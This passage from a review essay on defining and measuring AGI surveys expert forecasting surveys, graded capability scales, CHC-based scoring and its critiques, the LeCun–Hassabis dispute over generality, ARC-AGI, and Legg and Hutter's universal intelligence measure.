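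Some people may also have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a careful report published by the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake, stating that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, language models drafted most of that report, so it is weak evidence of how AI researchers read the question.

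The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents first estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would become automatable. They then named and dated an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. They were asked about full automation only after that, and could not consistently give it an earlier date than the occupation they had just named. People who answered the HLMI question did not have to name a hardest task, so they could easily read "every task" as every task that came to mind.

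Averaging may have widened the gap further. If 40 out of 100 respondents thought full automation would never happen, the average would reach 50% only when the other 60 gave it an average probability of 83%, which could take many decades. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together than those for a 50% chance, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

The gap reveals a weakness in both the definition and the respondents' forecasts. A standard that requires every task or job is met only when AI can do the hardest one, and neither wording lists the tasks or jobs. The respondents' dates also varied with how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of them gave the years in which HLMI would reach set probabilities, and half gave the probabilities for set years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's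 put it 34 years away. AI Impacts had expected this kind of problem and asked about human-level AI in several ways to reduce it. Quoting only 2047 as the experts' date for human-level AI leaves out their much later answer to nearly the same question.

### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 survey is still the latest published edition. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents to the 2023 survey had seen no models from after October 2023.

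The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose expert panel answered in April and May 2026, used a different definition of AGI. The system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

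The 2047 and 2050 forecasts use different definitions, so they don't show that experts now expect human-level AI three years later. The newer definition is easier to meet in that it omits physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, but harder in that it compares the machine with better workers. The 2050 date also assumes that AI will meet the definition this century.

### Which human the machine has to match

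The phrase "a human" could mean at least four things: the median person, a trained professional, the best specialist in each field, or all of humanity working together. Fletcher and Khan find a similar ambiguity in the AGI definitions of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

The median person is a poor standard for skilled work. Most adults cannot fly an airliner, so a machine that cannot fly one either would still match a typical human. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant someone typical of the profession, but their wording does not specify this, and one expert wrote to them that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was.

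Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing machines with "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". They take the tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and require machines to do better than that person at more than 90% of them. Fixing the year matters because AI tools help programmers get more done, which would otherwise raise the standard that machines have to meet. The person's working conditions matter too, since a programmer with a week and a search engine is much harder to beat than the same programmer with an hour and no internet. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, counts access and effort among the hidden conditions in "better than the average human".

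Even a careful definition can shift from one standard to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's main text requires AI to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote describes the threshold as outperforming "the top human performance". The first standard is much lower, since 10,000 people in a profession of 100,000 are at or above the 90th percentile.

The everyday phrase "anything a human can do" can shift between two meanings in a similar way. It could mean that the machine matches all the abilities of some ordinary person, or that it can do every task that at least one person can do. Under the second reading, the machine has to match the best mathematician at mathematics and the best violinist at the violin.

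The choice between typical and best human performance as the standard affects a forecast less if the forecaster expects AI to improve quickly. Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference. The respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. That 15-year gap is much smaller than the one between the survey questions about tasks and occupations. But the choice matters a great deal when judging a particular machine, which may be better than most people and worse than the best.

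Critics object that if AGI has to match the best specialist in every field, or all of humanity, then no human has general intelligence. Einstein, for example, would fail because he was not a great surgeon. This seems wrong for a term that takes people as its model of general intelligence. The objection also applies if the machine only has to match a trained professional in every job, since nobody is trained in all of them.

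The main reply is that developers can copy a machine. Training a surgeon takes many years and produces one person, who can do only one job at a time. If a machine can learn both surgery and roofing, its owner can run one copy for each job, and as many more as the hardware allows. It's fair to compare these copies with a workforce, which can do every job even though no single person can. Zhang and colleagues do this by asking what machines can do "collectively".

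Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, make a similar comparison for one occupation. They set the threshold for a superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In November 2026 they all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027. Their definition depends on which team the company would choose, so it works even though no member of the human team could do all of the work alone.

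The reply works well for questions about jobs, but it depends on what the copies cost and how well they work together. A thousand copies that each cost ten times as much as a worker would not replace many people. Copies of one model also tend to share its weaknesses. If one copy misreads a certain kind of contract, another copy checking its work may well make the same mistake, which a human colleague might catch.

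Because Zhang and colleagues' definition compares machines with a workforce, it could also be met by thousands of narrow systems, each built for one job. Together they could do everything a workforce does, even if none of them could learn a second job. Nilsson wanted to rule this out, so he asked for a single kind of system that could learn any job. Such a system does not need to know every job at the start, any more than a new employee does.

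## Scoring AI against human abilities

Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI requires a machine to be able to do every task, so it doesn't distinguish a machine that can do 95% of tasks from one that can do 5%. Several groups of researchers have instead proposed graded scales that measure a machine's progress by comparing it with people one ability at a time.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. They think a definition should:

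- judge what a system can do, not how it does it
- measure both breadth and performance
- require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks
- count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it
- use tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to score
- mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

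The table shows their full grid of breadth and level, with the systems of 2023 where they placed them.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
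| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition of AGI to Level 2 of their scale and OpenAI's charter to Level 4. They match Level 1 to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived. People who disagree about whether a system is AGI may therefore agree about its level and differ only on which level counts as AGI.

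"Levels of AGI" sometimes changes the group of people it compares systems with. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system's pictures are better than most people could draw. By the paper's own rule, the comparison should be with people who can draw, and an Expert system should rank in the top tenth of them. Drawing better than most of the general public doesn't establish that.

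A bigger gap is that the scale does not specify the tasks, or how many of them a system must pass. Suppose a machine attempts ten tasks and scores at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99, 99, 99, 95, 95, 92, 90, 60, 55 and 30. If a level requires passing most tasks, the machine is Expert, because it reaches at least the 90th percentile on seven. If a level requires nine of the ten, the machine is only Competent, and if it requires all ten, the machine is Emerging. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They leave the exact figure to later research. They do not supply a benchmark, but suggest one to which testers keep adding tasks, so that a system's level depends partly on whether testers can find something it cannot do.

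The scale also divides performance much more finely than breadth. It has only two columns for breadth, so it cannot show a system gradually becoming more general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out levels of generality.

### DeepMind's 2026 framework

In March 2026, a DeepMind group that included Morris and Legg proposed a way to fill in the missing tasks. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

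An evaluator would give the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that the developer could not train on them. An independent party would audit the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The evaluator would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score.

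The 2023 levels compare a machine with adults who have the relevant skill, whereas the 2026 sample represents all adults with at least an upper secondary education. The difference is small for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising objects. But a model that writes simple working code would outperform most of the 2026 sample and might still be worse than the median programmer.

The profile also shows weaknesses that a "most tasks" rule can hide. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They don't name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

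So far this is a plan for measurement, and the paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems. It reports large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill them, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build new tests.

### A score from human intelligence tests

Five months earlier, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 33 authors, had reported actual scores. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and turns this definition into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

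The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is built on more than a century of testing people. The theory's main tool is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It arranges abilities in three layers: dozens of narrow skills, such as remembering pairs of words, at the bottom; broad abilities, such as reasoning, in the middle; and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

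Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and gave each a weight of 10%.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
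| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe a campaign Napoleon never fought, without making one up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
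| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. These are 2025 results, and newer models may have a very different profile. As of August 2026, the paper's project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so later models have no official score. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, with memory storage as perhaps the largest obstacle.

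The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a new model with the best tests available at the time. Two graders may therefore reach different totals. The paper allows for this and leaves readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable.

A score of 100% is also harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. According to the paper, it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, and a college degree would not be enough. Many graduates could not answer the sample questions on calculus or the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without results from a sample of graduates, it is hard to know how many would count as generally intelligent by this measure.

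Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but requires it to measure up in every domain, not just on many tasks.

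### Combining ten scores into one

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the domain scores, which is the same as taking their arithmetic mean. A system that is perfect in nine domains and has no ability in the tenth scores 90%. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that this lets strength in some domains make up for total failure in another. If most long projects depend on memory, a system that cannot store new memories is less than nine tenths of the way to general intelligence.

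One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so the same system scores 0%. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes weak domains even more. It is also zero if any score is zero.

| Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
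| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| All ten at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The geometric mean, however, is too sensitive to small changes near zero. If the weakest domain improves from 0% to 1%, the total jumps from 0% to 63%, although the system can do hardly anything new. Similarly, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% instead of zero if a grader had given it 1% of the marks for memory storage instead of none.

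Fourati avoids choosing one mean by averaging over a whole family of them. For domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the general formula is

M(p) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati's "coherence" score is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, the total in the first version, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

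Fourati's intermediate results include a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which is above zero only because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using a number a thousand times smaller would halve the mean to about 8%, and keeping the zeros would make it 0%. The coherence score is much less sensitive to this choice. It would be about 22% without the replacement, so "near 24%" fairly describes what the method gives.

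It is less clear whether the method is right. Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the makers chose to make the questions. Fourati's result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but applying Fourati's geometric mean to the five skills within that domain gives 19% with the published weights and 5% with equal weights. The strictest means also treat every domain as essential, which is hard to accept because a deaf adult would score close to zero on auditory processing.

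Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the objection to their total score. They give almost the same example, a system that scores 90% but cannot store memories, and say that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

They could also reply that the dispute is about progress towards AGI, not about the definition. No domain can score above 100%, so the arithmetic mean reaches 100% only when all ten domains do, and then every other mean is 100% too. The choice of mean therefore affects whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, but not whether a given system qualifies as AGI.

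### Equal weights

The weights also matter only for scores below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and describe them as one of many reasonable options. Reynolds (2025) replies in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting isn't neutral, because it is a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. Speed, for example, may matter less than memory, since a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience.

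Choosing how to divide abilities into domains also affects how much each ability counts. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains, so long-term memory counts for 20% of the total instead of 10%.

Reynolds suggests weighting each ability by how closely it is linked to *g* in people, with adjustments for which abilities depend on which others. In an illustrative set of weights, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. Applied to the published domain scores, these weights raise GPT-5 from 57% to 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to 30%. They also slightly worsen the problem Reynolds began with, because memory storage gets only 7%, so a system that remembered nothing but was perfect at everything else would score 93%.

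Reynolds's other proposal deals with memory more directly: evaluators should repeat the tests after a delay and under changed conditions, and report separately whether the system keeps what it has learned. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, and a single round of testing would record only the 70%.

### Whether human tests suit machines

The ten domains come from patterns in human test results, and machines may have different patterns. People who do well in one domain tend to do well in the others. A healthy adult who writes well and can solve calculus problems can almost certainly remember what happened this morning. GPT-5, however, scored full marks for writing and mathematics and zero for memory storage.

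Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in machines by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. For 19 models with results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with typically 40% to 60% in people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning.

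The 90% figure doesn't mean that machines are more generally intelligent than people, because the sample mixes early models that were bad at everything with later ones that were much better at everything. A group of people ranging from toddlers to graduates would also produce a strong general factor. Krakauer acknowledges this and adds that models learn from overlapping data and that developers aim for good results on known benchmarks. The later fall is suggestive, but the final group has only four models. None of the five benchmarks measures memory storage, so the study cannot show whether the ten human domains are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities.

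This objection counts more against reading the total score like an IQ than against the definition. A short IQ test is informative about a person because people who do well on a few tasks tend to do well on many others. For a machine, an evaluator has to test each ability directly, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Their definition requires a machine to match people in every domain, and it does not assume that a machine's abilities in those domains are correlated.

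A more serious difficulty is that the same test may measure different things in a person and a machine. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers. For example, a person who hears a list of words and repeats it in a different order has to hold the list in working memory. A language model still has the whole list in its input when it answers, so its task is more like rearranging a written list. GPT-4 got full marks for this kind of working memory, but that may reveal little about how well it could keep track of a changing situation.

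Speed raises a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition gives it a tenth of the total AGI score, so a developer could raise a model's score by buying faster chips. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

Models may also have seen the questions before. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions and try similar new ones. They usually treat success on an existing set as necessary but not sufficient. DeepMind proposes keeping the questions private, which would protect better against this, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever audits the test.

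The two groups disagree most about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that can hide a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because this is what people use and the parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, and that a history question becomes a test of search if the system can look up the answer. They would decide for each test which tools to allow, and give the human participants the same ones. Under their approach, an assistant that saves notes about each conversation and consults them a week later could score well on memory if its notes were good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to ask whether the model itself had learned anything.

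## Defining AI by generality instead of by humans

Hendrycks and colleagues measure generality by the range of human abilities, so a machine gets no credit for an ability that no person has. Critics say that evolution made humans specialists, good at what helped their ancestors survive and bad at most other things, so "human-level" and "general" mean different things. Several researchers have therefore tried to define general or advanced AI without using human abilities as the standard.

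### Are humans general?

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that researchers shouldn't use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, as they often do. He defines AGI as covering every skill that anything could learn, including skills that no human could. For example, nobody can learn to find a faint pattern in 10,000 columns of figures at a glance, so a machine with exactly human abilities couldn't either, and it would be human-level AI without being AGI. This follows from his definition, but few others use one so demanding. Legg and Goertzel require only the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, so people meet that standard by definition.

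Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One co-author is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta. They dispute two claims about human generality. The first is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. They point out that the average adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster. The second is that humans can train for any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write.

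Chess is weaker evidence that human abilities are narrow than tasks that people cannot learn at all, like Yampolskiy's. People reach only a limited level at chess, but they can learn it, so it still counts towards the breadth of their abilities. The same is true of echolocation, another of the paper's examples. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though far less well than bats do.

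### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Goldfeder and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. The two men reportedly also said that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, because a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious and beside the point, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

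Hassabis's words mostly match this summary. A few weeks before the paper appeared, he responded to LeCun's claim on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and described them as approximate Turing machines. He also conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree, which the paper leaves out. He accepted that Carlsen may not play optimally, but found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all. Musk gave no argument of his own, and his whole post was "Demis is right", as quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

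The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the word "general". Both accept that people can learn many things evolution did not prepare them for, but only within limits. Hassabis calls a system general because of what it could learn without those limits, while LeCun says it is not general, because the limits prevent it from learning some things.

Neither usage is much help in grading machines. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop could also run any learning program, so Hassabis's usage excludes almost nothing. LeCun's usage excludes everything, because no physical system could learn more than a tiny fraction of the possible ways to sort even very simple pictures. A picture of ten black or white pixels has 1,024 possible versions, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, or about 10³⁰⁸, to sort those versions into two groups. By this standard, people and all future machines are about equally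 narrow.

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a reasonable position close to LeCun's, that "AGI" is a misleading name and "human-level AI" would be better. The post distinguishes this purely terminological complaint from the way LeCun usually argues. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. In a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said he hated the term and suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. A new name wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because LeCun and his co-authors also make an engineering claim, that specialized systems will outperform general ones.

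### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. It does not need any of these skills at the start. The measure of progress is how fast it learns new ones.

The case for specialization rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, there are 16 possible sequences of four bits. Each three-bit start, such as 000, is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so any method of predicting the fourth bit is right exactly half the time across all 16. However, *What are the no free lunch theorems*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this result covers all theoretically possible sequences, including random ones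 and ones designed to trick the predictor. The world has structure, and a method that exploits it can beat the alternatives on the problems people care about.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. They conclude that a system built to both predict protein structures and fold laundry is unlikely to beat specialists at either. AlphaFold supports this conclusion, but the argument is strongest when tasks have nothing in common. Arithmetic helps with both bookkeeping and physics, so a system doesn't have to learn it separately for each. They acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, and warn that unrelated ones can interfere with each other. They also allow that a general system could match specialists if it developed specialized parts. This makes the claim hard to refute, since its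 defenders could say that any successful general system is specialized internally.

The paper requires a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and finds that seven existing definitions each fail at least one of these tests. It rejects four as inconsistent, mainly because they apply "general" to something that covers only human abilities or a limited set of tasks. Most of that criticism would no longer apply if the definitions used another name.

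SAI has its own problems. It still uses humans as the standard, and it requires a machine to exceed them at "any" task they can do, which is stricter than the "most" in many AGI definitions. The paper's abstract limits this to important tasks, but the formal definition does not. The paper also relies on "utility" to exclude endless pointless tasks, but doesn't define the term.

Learning speed is also a misleading measure unless it accounts for what a system already knows. Suppose one machine has read a million Danish tax forms and learns to fill in this year's form in an hour. Another has seen only 50 forms of any kind and takes a day. Although the first machine learned faster, the second made much better use of its experience.

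### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. Priors are what the system knows before it starts learning, whether from evolution or from its designers. Experience is the practice and data it gets afterwards. Developers can always make a machine more skilful by supplying more of either, so skill alone is no evidence of intelligence.

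The full formula uses program lengths to measure each quantity and adds weights for the value of each task and skill. Without those details, the idea for a single task is

efficiency ≈ generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty measures how much the task differs from what the system has practised. If the two tax machines face an equally difficult form, and the number of forms each has seen is a fair measure of everything it knows, the second is 20,000 times as efficient as the first.

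*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition but doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills captures everything people mean by intelligence. Someone who learns slowly but eventually understands a subject deeply could seem more intelligent than a quick learner who stops early. Similarly, a child may learn a new language with little instruction yet make reasoning errors that an adult would avoid, so which of them is more intelligent depends on whether learning or present ability matters more.

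### The ARC-AGI tests

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly for a real system. His ARC-AGI tests approximate it by making every task new and assuming as little prior knowledge as possible. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Memorized facts and language help little. Chollet assumes only "Core Knowledge", the basic concepts people have from birth or very early childhood, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

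After systems beat the first version of ARC-AGI by using a great deal of computing power, the designers made ARC-AGI-2 harder. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private tasks, although people find them easy. The figure is a poor guide to today's models, but it shows that a task can be easy for people and hard for machines without requiring much knowledge. Systems with similar accuracy also differ in cost-efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC-AGI results.

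ARC-AGI-3 replaces the single puzzles with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to act to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score takes into account how many actions the player uses compared with people who are also new to the game. If a person finishes a level in 20 actions and a machine finishes it in 200, the machine needed ten times as much experience. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions because it measures at least some of the experience in the formula.

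The score counts a model's actions in the test games but not its earlier experience, so a developer could first train the model on thousands of home-made games in the same style. Keeping the test games private prevents memorization but not this kind of practice. Aguilera Briones makes a related objection, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The move to interactive games partly answers this objection, because they require exploration and planning as well as pattern recognition. But a system could still be good at small games on a grid and bad at learning a trade.

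Aguilera Briones also notes that the definition leaves open whether doing well at tasks set by others is enough, or whether a system must choose its own goals. Two people could agree on a model's ARC-AGI-3 score and still disagree about whether a system that only acts on request is generally intelligent.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed the human comparison more completely. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten earlier definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this as a formula:

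Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a maze or a job.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
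- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 58 as wrong, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

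An invented example with only two environments shows how the measure works. In the first, which takes 3 bits to describe, the agent chooses between two buttons, one of which always gives a reward. The second is chess, which takes 10 bits. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) One agent plays chess perfectly but can do nothing else. The other tries actions at random and repeats those that earned a reward.

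| | Two buttons | Chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | |
| Chess program's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 |
| Simple learner's reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9/8 + 0 ≈ 0.113 |

The simple learner scores about 115 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a basic learning program above IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because Deep Blue would be useless if someone changed the rules of chess. They say a person might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the brain processes signals from the human senses. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, considers every environment it could be in and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

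Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. But Υ is a weighted average, so an agent only has to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones to get a high score.

A more serious problem is that no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe Υ as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that one can approach its value but never compute it exactly, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as any sequence that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned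 sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system qualifies.

### The choice of reference machine

Complexity also depends on the computer, or "reference machine", that runs the programs. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, for example, chess might take only 2 bits and the two buttons 9. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the simple learner about 0.002, which reverses their ranking even though the agents and environments are the same.

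The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight in Υ, though Legg and Hutter thought it would matter little. One machine can simulate another using a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to any K. A few hundred extra bits are unimportant when measuring the complexity of a very long string. But K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

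Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof constructs an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the reference machine makes this environment very simple to describe, the environment gets most of the weight in the total score, so following the chosen policy is almost the best thing to do. That policy could even be to do nothing. AIXI can score close to the minimum if the machine used to build it differs from the one used to measure it.

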